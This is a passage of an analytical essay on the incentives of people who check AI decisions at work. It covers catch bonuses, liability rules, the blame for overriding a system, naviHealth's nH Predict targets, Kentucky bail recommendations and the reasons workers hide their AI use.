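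Airports have also found it hard to make planted cases convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After adjusting for how the images were chosen, they found that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8 percent when it had placed the threat in a bag. Screeners at work probably recognize fewer fakes, because the raters knew that every image was fake and had just been taught what to look for. An earlier study by Bassetti found that screeners do recognize some, though. If they learn to look for the flaws, their scores become a weaker measure of whether they would find a real bomb.

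Regulators have begun to suggest similar tests for people who review automated decisions. The ICO's *Human review* guidance lists the option of "mystery shopping," in which an organization gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful. The guidance does not link the results to pay.

### Bonuses for deciding without the AI

*When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for workers who solve a case themselves and get it right. If the bonus equals the cost of working alone divided by the worker's chance of being right, it exactly repays her effort on average. She then does best to decide for herself rather than accept the AI's answer whenever she is even slightly more accurate than the AI. For example, if working alone costs her $1 and she is right 90 percent of the time, the bonus is about $1.11.

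This bonus does not solve the problem of rare errors. In the model, the worker can either accept the AI's answer or solve the case alone, so someone who is right 90 percent of the time should still accept every answer from an AI that is right 99 percent of the time. Finding the 1 percent of answers that are wrong requires checking the AI's work, which this bonus does not reward.

To test the idea, the researchers recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose a category themselves. One group of 60 earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. The third group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 6 pence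 if they had chosen it themselves when the AI's confidence was low. Everyone could earn up to £1.80 on top of a fixed payment.

| Bonus for own correct answers | AI answers accepted | Final answers correct | Photographs completed | Chose to decide, then gave the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 | 17.3% |
| On every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 | 45.4% |
| Only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 | 31.8% |

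Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. The paper reports the accuracy differences as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, the fall in acceptance would easily be statistically significant, while the accuracy differences would need to be more than three times as large.

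Much of this fall was not a reduction in overreliance. On photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, participants without a bonus accepted only 22 percent of the AI's answers, compared with 15 percent for those with the bonus on every photograph and 13 percent for those with the targeted bonus. The targeted bonus raised accuracy on these photographs from about 50 percent to 57 percent. This is the most encouraging result, but it too is imprecise because the groups were so small.

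Acceptance fell more on photographs where the AI was better than people, from 73 percent to 30 percent with the general bonus and to 52 percent with the targeted one. The paper calls this underreliance, yet accuracy on these photographs rose. One likely reason is that many participants opted to decide for themselves and then entered the AI's answer, which the bonus rules allowed. Some said they did this for the money. Others may have reached the same answer on their own, so the last column of the table may overstate the gaming. At the insurer, a reviewer could do the same by clicking "decide myself" and retyping the draft's decision.

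The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental workload. Multiplying accuracy by photographs completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with the general one, so an insurer with a backlog might not consider it an improvement. The targeted bonus also gives reviewers no reason to question errors that the AI makes confidently. According to the paper, such bonuses are harder to introduce for employees on fixed salaries. None of the participants was doing their regular job.

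An employer might instead pay for visible effort, such as the time a reviewer spends reading the claim file. In the model by Huang and colleagues, rewarding observable checking effort leads a wider range of workers to check, although stronger incentives do not always leave the employer better off. The weakness of paying for reading time is that a reviewer can keep a file open without reading it.

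### Bonuses for confirmed catches

The insurer could also pay the reviewer only when she corrects an AI error and someone confirms that she was right. The impossibility result of Yin and colleagues does not apply here, because it covers only rules that base pay on which final decisions were correct. Under those rules, the reviewer earns the same for a correct letter whether the AI got it right or she fixed it. This catch bonus also depends on the AI's original draft, so the insurer no longer pays her for the AI's successes.

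The bonus still has to grow as errors become rarer, by as much as pay per correct claim does. But the insurer pays it proportionally less often, so the expected cost stays at about $1 per claim.

| What the insurer pays for | Payment at 1% errors | Payment at 0.1% errors | Expected pay per claim at 1% | Expected pay per claim at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct claim | $125 | $1,250 | About $125 | About $1,250 |
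| Every corrected sentinel, at 4% of drafts | $31.25 | $31.25 | $1 | $1 |
| Every confirmed catch | $125 | $1,250 | $1 | $1 |

Catch bonuses can also vary with the cost of the mistake. If the reviewer earns a quarter of the loss she prevents and the error rate is 0.1 percent, she gains from checking any claim where an error would cost more than $5,000. She would check the house-fire refusal but not the windscreen claim. Sentinels can give her the same incentive only if the insurer varies the bonus or planting rate by type of claim.

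To pay workers for correctly overriding the AI, an insurer needs a log of both the AI's draft and the worker's edits. It also needs a reliable way to determine the right decision, such as a second reviewer who does not know which version came from the AI. This costs less than verifying every claim because only overrides need confirmation. But it works poorly where the right answer is a matter of judgment or is not known until years later.

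With a catch bonus, both sides also have to tolerate rare, large payments. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a reviewer who carefully checks 1,000 claims has a 45 percent chance of catching nothing and earning no bonus for $1,000 of effort. She would probably want more than $1,250 per catch to accept that risk, and her manager might struggle to explain a $50,000 bonus, a quarter of a $200,000 claim, on one payslip. Sentinels provide steadier income. The insurer can also announce how common they are, whereas a catch bonus motivates the reviewer only if she believes there are genuine errors to find.

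Unless someone properly confirms her catches, she can earn bonuses through needless overrides, for example by changing one reasonable settlement figure to another. Proper confirmation prevents this, but she may still have a reason not to report a recurring fault. Suppose she discovers that the system refuses burst-pipe claims whenever the invoice is a photograph. Each such claim is worth $125 to her until the fault is fixed, so reporting it would end that income. The insurer could offset this by paying her at least as much for the report as she would lose in bonuses. The case for catch bonuses rests on this arithmetic rather than on trials with employees.

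### Liability for errors that get through

The law can also affect supervision by deciding who pays for the harm an AI causes. An operator who must pay for all the harm has a reason to make any check that costs less than the harm it prevents on average. This incentive still weakens as errors become rarer, but the value of checking falls too.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional, such as a doctor or engineer, who uses an AI's recommendation to decide whether to do something risky. In the model, the AI sometimes hallucinates, meaning that its recommendation rests on false information and is no better than a coin toss. The professional can pay for a check that exposes some hallucinations. Harm to other people also damages the professional's reputation, regardless of who is legally liable.

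The model predicts that if the operator (the professional) is liable, they will do the right amount of checking for any given AI. But the developer then has no reason to make the AI more accurate, because customers cannot observe its investment in accuracy and so will not pay more for it. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest but distorts the operator's decisions.

In one of the paper's illustrative examples, the risky activity earns the operator 4 units and has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it costs others 20 and the operator 4 in lost reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80 percent of hallucinations. An operator who is liable for the harm avoids the activity if the AI's information is sound less than about 14 percent of the time. Between 14 and 89 percent, the operator checks favourable recommendations before following them, and above 89 percent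 follows them unchecked. If the developer is liable instead, the operator follows every favourable recommendation without checking, however unreliable the AI is.

Developer liability can also cause too much checking. Operators with a lot of reputation at stake may use and check an AI so unreliable that they would have avoided the risky activity altogether if they had been liable. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better only when it gets people to make worthwhile checks. Once the AI is accurate enough, developer liability is better because it keeps the developer investing, so the best rule may change as the technology improves.

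A compromise would make operators liable unless they checked the AI's output. In the model this encourages checking, but sometimes only to shift the blame. Suppose an operator will follow the AI's advice whatever a check finds, 1 percent of such decisions each cause $10,000 of harm, and a check costs $20. Checking shifts liability to the developer unless it exposes a fault. A check that exposes half of the faults saves the operator an average of $50 in damages, while one that exposes 90 percent saves only $10. The operator therefore makes the weak check and skips the thorough one, and the weak check prevents no harm because the operator follows the advice anyway.

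These results are purely theoretical, and the model assumes that the person who decides also pays any damages. That may be true of an architect in sole practice, but it isn't true of the claims reviewer. If courts hold the insurer liable for wrongly refusing claims, it has a stronger reason to want careful checks, but it still has to give her a reason to make them. If it can escape liability by proving that someone reviewed the draft, it may settle for a record that she opened the file and clicked "approve".

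## What it costs a worker to overrule the system or report its failures

A check prevents a mistake only if the reviewer acts on what she finds. The checking condition assumes she will. But changing a draft can take time, lead to an awkward conversation with her manager or lower her performance score, and telling the company that the system keeps making the same mistake can have worse consequences for her. If these consequences would lead her to approve the draft even after finding a mistake, she has no reason to check it.

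### Unequal blame

The reviewer risks more blame for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly approving its draft. If she approves a draft that turns out to be wrong, she can share the blame by pointing out that the system recommended it, that the company chose the system and that her colleagues approve similar drafts every day. If she replaces a correct draft with a wrong decision, anyone who checks the log can see that the system was right and that she changed its answer, so she bears the blame alone.

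A simple calculation shows how sure she must be before an override is in her interest. Let x be the chance, in her judgment, that the draft is wrong. Let A be the blame she expects for approving a wrong draft, B the blame for overriding a correct one, and k the cost to her of making any override, right or wrong. Approving costs her xA on average and overriding costs her k + (1 − x)B, so she overrides only if

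x > (k + B) / (A + B).

The table expresses each cost as the amount she would pay to avoid it. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Blame for a wrong approval (A) | Blame for a wrong override (B) | Cost of any override (k) | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame | $100 | $100 | $0 | 50% |
| Blame shared with the system | $25 | $100 | $0 | 80% |
| Shared blame and a written justification | $25 | $100 | $5 | 84% |
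| The same, with a mild limit on overrides | $25 | $100 | $20 | 96% |
| The same, with a strict limit on overrides | $25 | $100 | $30 | She never overrides |

The worker can avoid blame for wrong overrides by being right, so checking carefully still helps her. But a target that limits how often she overrides the system counts right and wrong overrides alike. Once k exceeds A, she does best to approve drafts she knows are wrong.

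Her conscience makes her more willing to override the system. If any wrong decision also troubles her as much as losing $100 would, she overrides once she is 68 percent sure under the mild limit, or 71 percent sure under the strict one.

### How a recommendation changed judges' decisions

The best evidence that a recommendation can shift blame comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. In March 2011, the state's courts began using a 12-question checklist to score each arrested person's risk of being rearrested or missing a court date. A court officer could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. That June, a new state law kept the scoring method the same but added a recommendation to release people with low or moderate scores without money bail.

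Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this change to test why recommendations matter. If a recommendation only informs judges about risk, adding one should have no effect, because they could already learn the risk level. If it also protects them from blame, they should release more of the people it covers.

In Albright's model, a judge weighs two possible harms to their reputation. Requiring money bail may keep someone in jail, which does some harm, but releasing someone who then commits a crime does much more. For example, suppose the first harm averages 4 units and the second is 40. The judge requires bail whenever the chance of reoffending exceeds 10 percent. If a recommendation to release cuts the second harm from 40 units to 25, that threshold rises to 16 percent, although the judge's view of the defendant has not changed.

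Albright examined about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. After the law took effect, release without money rose by about 50 percent among people with low or moderate scores, compared with what the trend for high-risk defendants would predict. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases, and that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, a group about whom the risk label can have given judges little information.

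Overriding the recommendation took only a few spoken words, such as "flight risk", so paperwork is unlikely to explain the effect. The study is more convincing in ruling out new information about risk than in showing that blame was the cause. Judges may instead have deferred to the legislature or gone along with a new default. Albright describes the results as consistent with reduced liability and supports that reading with anecdotes. In one, a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail decision did not match the risk assessment. In another, a school therapist described how hard it would be to let someone go after software had labelled them high risk.

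Protection from blame made Kentucky's judges more lenient, which may have corrected excessive caution. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released person reoffends or fails to appear. Nobody can observe whether someone held in jail would have come back to court. In 2018, for example, a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who could not pay. He spent 83 days in jail before his trial, so nothing that happened later could have shown that the decision was a mistake.

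The same protection would apply when a reviewer follows a bad recommendation. At the insurer, an audit may easily find a claim that the company should not have paid, but a customer who was wrongly refused may never appeal. Refusing a claim is therefore already the safer choice for the reviewer, and it is even safer when the draft recommends refusal.

Decision-makers may also use this protection deliberately. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to deal with competing pressures from surrounding institutions. A score can make a decision look more legitimate, but Esthappan argues that the tools' errors can also damage the legitimacy of judges who use them.

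### Time and justification

Clerks in Poland's job centres were allowed to override the software that sorted job seekers into categories, which determined what help they could apply for, but rarely did so. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed clerks overriding just under 1 in 100 results. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

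AlgorithmWatch reports that in an official evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. These answers cast doubt on whether clerks agreed with the software in the more than 99 percent of cases where they did not overrule it. But they do not prove that clerks approved results they thought were wrong, because a clerk could consider a category accurate and still not find it useful.

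Some clerks adjusted a person's profile to match what that person hoped for, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The clerks also recorded the interview answers, such as which of 22 preset obstacles to finding work applied, so they could have influenced the result before the software produced it, without leaving an override in the log. A claims reviewer could do something similar by correcting the description of a claim and running it again. If overriding the system causes workers enough trouble, an employer may lose the record of its staff's disagreements as well as some of the corrections.

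The government scrapped the system in 2019, after the state audit office had found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory and the Constitutional Court had ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law what data the system could use. The decision did not come from clerks exposing the system's errors through overrides.

### Targets and discipline at naviHealth

The most detailed account of an employer discouraging workers from deviating from an algorithm's estimates concerns naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer. NaviHealth manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of six million earlier patients and estimates how long they will need to stay.

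Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal naviHealth documents that set targets for case managers, the employees who follow patients' progress. In 2022, the total length of their patients' stays had to be within 3 percent of the software's prediction. In 2023, naviHealth narrowed this to less than 1 percent. If the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays had to total less than 101 days.

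An allowance this small leaves little room for a patient who needs much more time. A nursing-home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient who the software predicted would leave after 13.2 days, although the patient had a prescription for 16 more days of intravenous medicine. Those 16 days would use up the allowance for about 120 patients with the same predicted stay under a 1 percent target, or about 40 under the earlier 3 percent target. The case manager could offset the extra days only if other patients left early.

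Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target exposed them to discipline, including dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Another case manager, who had 27 patients to follow and 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process every case correctly. Heavy caseloads made the targets harder to challenge, because a case manager who wanted to argue for a longer stay had to find time to assemble the evidence.

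UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to use it that way. A spokesperson said that the 1 percent target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Ross and Herman have strong evidence that the target existed, because it appears in the company's own documents. Their evidence on how managers enforced it comes from a few former employees, so it cannot show how many decisions the target changed.

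A lawsuit that patients' families began in November 2023 may produce better evidence. UnitedHealth Group states in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not deny it, and that only physicians can deny it, which they do without relying on nH Predict. On this account, a coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it. But the former case managers said physicians turned down most requests for extensions.

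Even if the company's account is right, the target could affect who receives care. It gives a coordinator a reason to send a case to a physician for possible denial instead of approving a longer stay. The physician may then decide the case without looking at the prediction.

On March 9, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017 (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That figure does not separate the effect of the software from the effects of the new contractor and new management practices. The case had not reached trial by September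 2026, when the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to October 14.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, notes that nH Predict predates today's AI agents and suggests that the case may be an early sign of disputes over them. The Polish and Kentucky tools are even older and simpler. Language models could make this kind of target easier to impose, because a company that logs every edit to a draft can count how often workers depart from the system's output, even in tasks such as writing letters, where there was never a single number to compare.

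### Being overruled or ignored

An employee who overrides the system may suffer for it and still change nothing. In 2021, naviHealth staff in at least two states complained internally that physicians were refusing care the staff had recommended, including for two patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. According to Ross and Herman, a supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told employees to keep documenting their cases as well as they could. A senior clinical manager later said the company was not aware of these complaints.

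If someone higher up reverses four of every five overrides, an employee has to make five, on average, to help one customer. Managers who repeatedly dismiss good overrides may therefore see fewer of them.

How hard it is for hospital workers to override an alert depends on their rank. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarizes a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert told her a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukaemia. But hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert, and she needed a physician's approval to override it.

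Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, faced a more dangerous alert. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid, but he saw that the patient was on dialysis, so the fluid could overwhelm her body and collect in her lungs. Scientific American reports that the charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and that he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* gives a different ending, in which the physician ordered a slow infusion of fluid. This happened a few years before 2026, according to the AI Incident Database (2026).

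Hart had better information about the patient, but he had to defy a superior to use it, while the physician could change the treatment with an order. Both accounts depend heavily on Hart's own description, and neither shows how often nurses in his position give way. They suggest a practical weakness in protocols that let only senior staff override an alert, because the person who examines the patient must first persuade someone who has not. In Hart's case, a physician happened to be within earshot.

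### Reporting a recurring failure

An employee who reports a recurring fault gains little herself from the repair and may bear most of the burden of getting it done. She has to gather examples, convince someone that they form a pattern, and perhaps embarrass the manager who chose the system.

Reporting a fault can also expose a worker's own mistakes. Suppose the claims reviewer notices that the system wrongly refuses burst-pipe claims with photographed invoices, and that she has already approved 40 of those refusals. Reporting the fault could help all 40 customers, but it would also reveal 40 mistakes under her name. If she corrects the next refusal without reporting the fault, her record stays clean. The longer she has missed a fault, the more valuable her report is to the company, but the more it may hurt her.

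An employer could remove this obstacle by promising not to hold earlier approvals against anyone who reports the fault behind them. The American aviation regulator similarly waives penalties for many unintentional violations when pilots report them promptly.

In surveys on workplace accidents, the organizational psychologist Tahira Probst and her colleagues have found that employees who feel less secure in their jobs leave more of their accidents unreported. These surveys don't establish that insecurity causes the underreporting, and applying them to AI is an inference. Like reporting an accident, reporting an AI failure may make an employee look careless if she missed the failure earlier, but it may also show why the company still needs her.

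Whether workers report failures may also depend on psychological safety, the shared belief that people can speak up without punishment or humiliation. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in hospital units and found more recorded errors in units where staff felt able to discuss mistakes. She concluded that these staff were probably reporting more of their errors, not making more. If the same holds for AI, a department may report no failures because its system is reliable or because its staff are afraid to speak up.

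An organization with an error management culture treats mistakes as something to discuss and learn from. Liu, Tian and Chen (2026), in *When artificial intelligence becomes a job resource*, surveyed employees who regularly used AI at work, in two waves 20 days apart. Those who used AI more also reported more confidence, hope, optimism and resilience, and this link was stronger among people who saw their workplace as tolerant of errors. The study measured innovation but not whether anyone reported an AI error. It is some evidence that a tolerant workplace makes people more comfortable with AI, but that comfort could lead them either to report more faults or to look for them less.

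NaviHealth is a more direct example of reporting, though it is only one company. Staff first raised their concerns internally, and some former employees later spoke to reporters. Most asked for anonymity because they feared professional or legal consequences.

### Legal protection and its limits

The EU's AI Act deals more with what overseers must be able to do than with what may happen to them afterwards. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organizations deploying these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

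Neither article expressly forbids employers from counting overrides or setting a target for them. A lawyer could argue that a reviewer who loses her bonus for overriding has no real authority or support, but would need a regulator or court to accept that reading.

The AI Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections could cover a reviewer who reveals that her employer claims to have human oversight but doesn't practice it. It is less clear whether they would cover her for reporting that the system misreads photographed invoices, because an AI system can make mistakes without anyone breaking the law.

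American rules on health insurance have mostly addressed who makes a decision and on what basis. In April 2023, Medicare's regulators required private plans, starting in 2024, to judge medical necessity on each patient's circumstances and not rely on software that ignores them. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed professionals. These rules protect a patient's right to have a human decide, but they leave employers considerable freedom in how they evaluate and pay the people who make those decisions.

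The UnitedHealth lawsuit may indirectly limit employers' freedom to penalize staff for departing from an algorithm. The remaining claims rest on statements in the company's insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians make its coverage decisions. The court ordered the company to produce records of these workers' pay and discipline, accepting that the records could help show whether it kept that promise. If the plaintiffs succeed, penalties for departing from an algorithm will become evidence against the employer that imposed them.

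Collective agreements could protect employees more directly, for example by barring discipline for overrides made in good faith. But complete immunity would encourage too many overrides. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier calculation still expects $25 of blame for approving a wrong draft but none for a wrong override, and each override takes $5 worth of effort. She would then override any draft she thought had more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and could spoil many correct ones.

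A better rule would hold her equally responsible for wrong approvals and wrong overrides. The insurer could have an auditor review a sample of her approvals and overrides without knowing which decisions came from the system, and could count an override against her only if it was mistaken. This would be fairer than limiting all overrides, but it depends on auditors who can tell what the right decision was.

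She would also need time to use her right to override. Suppose she works 480 minutes a day and her target is 200 claims, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If an override takes 12 minutes and 10 drafts a day need one, the overrides take two hours. At her usual pace, she can then approve only 150 other drafts, for a total of 160 claims. If her manager keeps the target at 200, she can meet it only by rushing the remaining drafts or leaving some of the errors in place.

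## Visible, hidden and required use of AI

Case managers at naviHealth risked discipline for departing from an algorithm's estimates. Other workers worry about seeming too dependent on AI. If the claims reviewer approves nearly every draft, her manager may conclude that the system works well, or that she adds nothing to it. An *image concern* is a worry about what one's use of AI signals to managers, colleagues or clients. It can lead people to reject good advice or hide that they took it. Employers who reward AI use create the opposite pressure.

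### An experiment with 450 freelancers

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to measure the effect of being watched. Each sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The job took about half an hour and paid $10. After choosing a category, workers saw the recommendation of an AI that they knew to be right 85 percent of the time. If it differed, they could keep their answer or switch.

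Almog told the workers that 30 percent of them would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Half of these observed workers also read a message saying that the specialist already knew all the candidates had good records on Upwork.

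All the workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had instructions to judge only who would be most accurate in the same task with the same AI.

| What the specialist saw | Switched to the AI's answer | Switched when the AI disagreed | First answers correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 30.5% | 64.0% | 55.3% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy and switching | 26.5% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 76.3% |
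| Accuracy and switching, with the extra message | 25.9% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 76.5% |

The figures for the observed groups are the unobserved group's average plus Almog's estimated effects. The switching rate was 26.2 percent for the two observed groups together, compared with 30.5 percent for the unobserved group, and final accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 79.1 percent. Over 50 photographs, observed workers made on average about two fewer switches and one or two more mistakes than unobserved workers. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

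The extra message made no difference. Almog had expected it to reduce the effect by imitating a longer relationship, in which the evaluator already knows the worker is good. Instead, workers often said it raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. One sentence about a good record may also be a poor substitute for years with the same manager.

### Less reliance without better checking

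The observed workers relied less on the AI but did not get better at spotting its bad recommendations, so the drop in reliance does not suggest better oversight. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but got no more of them right, and they spent no extra time deciding whether to switch to the AI's answer. When they kept their own answer over the AI's, they were, if anything, wrong more often than the unobserved workers.

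Almog also reversed a random 14 percent of the switches in the unobserved workers' decisions. Their average accuracy gain from using the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, close to the observed workers' gain of 20.3. Being watched therefore reduced the gain about as much as discarding some of the AI's advice at random. An employer who measured vigilance by how often workers departed from the AI would have rated the observed workers higher.

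The AI in this experiment was much more accurate than the workers, so rejecting more of its advice was almost certain to lower their accuracy. With a less accurate AI, the same reluctance might have raised accuracy by luck. The workers also had little to check beyond a blurred photograph, whereas a claims reviewer may have a repair estimate or a policy document. The experiment is strong evidence that being observed changes how much workers rely on AI, but it cannot show whether a claims reviewer would read files more carefully if her manager could see how often she agreed with it.

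Almog's model shows why someone might knowingly give a worse answer. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever the AI is more likely to be right than she is. If she expects a penalty for relying on the AI, she switches only when her confidence in her own answer is below

κ − λ,

where κ is the AI's chance of being right and λ is the penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers.

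The way the freelancers scored other workers suggests how large the penalty could be. Almog had 93 returning workers score 20 real profiles of other workers. The evaluators earned more if the worker they were later paired with did well, so they had a financial reason to care only about accuracy. On average, they added one point for each percentage point of accuracy but deducted 0.36 points for each percentage point of switching. Three extra switches therefore lowered a candidate's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. If the specialist used the same weights, a worker seeking the best score would keep any answer she was more than 49 percent sure of (0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49), even though the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

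Prejudice may not fully explain this penalty. If two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more answers right unaided. But the evaluators were predicting how well people would do with the AI's help.

Almog also asked the workers which of three compliments they wanted in their public feedback. When the feedback would also mention their AI use, the share who chose "confidence in your own judgment" rose from 11.9 to 25.8 percent. Almog concludes that workers fear heavy reliance will make them look unsure of themselves. However, the instructions reminded these workers that heavy AI use might concern future employers, which may have influenced their choice.

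### Why workers hide their use of AI

Almog's freelancers could use the AI less, but they could not hide how much they used it. An employee who pastes a document into a chatbot on her phone can hide her use, and she may have some reason to. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which suggest that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do think this of them.

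In the first experiment described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined doing a task with either AI or an ordinary software tool. Those who imagined using AI expected to look lazier and more replaceable, and were less willing to tell others how they had done the task. In another, 1,215 people rated fictional employees. They judged those who had help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who had help from a colleague or no help.

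The penalty depended on who was judging and on the task. When participants played hiring managers, those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it every day. The penalty disappeared for a digital task that clearly suited AI. The participants were judging strangers from short descriptions, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for an employee with an established reputation.

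Studies of programmers also disagree about the penalty. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found that reviewers of identical code rated an engineer's competence 9 percent lower when they believed the engineer had used AI. But *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found no penalty among professionals, 97.8 percent of whom used AI to write code. The paper offers two explanations, that AI use was normal for these reviewers and that the disclosure still named a person as the author accountable for the code.

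Common use may not remove the penalty everywhere. The software company Atlassian reports in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* that 94 percent of American knowledge workers use AI at work and that about three in four are open about it. Yet participants in its experiment were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a fictional colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI.

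Hiding AI use is risky, because being found out damages trust even more than disclosing it, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. Suppose that disclosing would hurt the claims reviewer as much as losing $100, and being found out would hurt her as much as losing $300. She is then better off, on average, hiding it as long as the chance of being found out is below one in three.

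In *Why Hide AI Use?*, Mizrak and Karakaya (2026) surveyed 635 marketing employees who used AI. Fear of negative evaluation, anxiety about AI, feeling that AI threatened their creativity, and trust in management best predicted whether employees hid their use. Job insecurity and unclear company rules were also part of some combinations of factors associated with concealment. These associations do not show that making jobs more secure would make people more open about using AI.

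An interview in Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), *The Fabricated Front*, illustrates what such workers may fear. The owner of a small handyman business realized that the company's graphic designer was using AI for everything. The owner began writing instructions to her as if prompting the AI, without confronting her, and remarked that it would make sense to "skip the middleman".

Workers who conceal their AI use do not always plan to deceive. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance work, the most common approach was to disclose AI use only if a client asked, which 16 workers (39 percent) did. Only three said they would avoid disclosing it at all. Many workers thought AI use was so ordinary that raising it unprompted would be awkward.

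### Hiding the time that AI saves

A worker may admit to using AI but conceal how much faster it makes her. Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed 1,250 interviews that Anthropic's AI interviewer conducted with professionals about their work. One software developer finished an investigation in 16 minutes, didn't tell the employer, and took the rest of the day off to make a long weekend. The developers in that team shared their AI methods openly with each other, but the developer said, "We completely hide it from management and our product people."

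Workers can hide how little effort they put into a piece of work more easily than they can hide that an AI wrote it. A colleague may recognize an AI's writing style or run the text through detection software, but no software can determine from a finished memo how long someone worked on it. In 82 percent of the interviews that touched on how much labour went into a piece of work, people described creating or allowing a false impression of it, and in under 6 percent they described avoiding one. A language model classified the interviews, and the 82 percent includes both people who set out to create a false impression and people who merely let one arise.

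Trattner (2026), in *The question behind AI panic*, compares workers hiding what AI saves them to "soldiering", the deliberately slow factory work that the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor described in 1911. Workers paid by the piece held back because employers cut the rate per piece when they produced more. Trattner cites a survey by Glean, a workplace AI company, in which 36 percent of the workers who said AI improved their output and quality also said they hid how much it helped.

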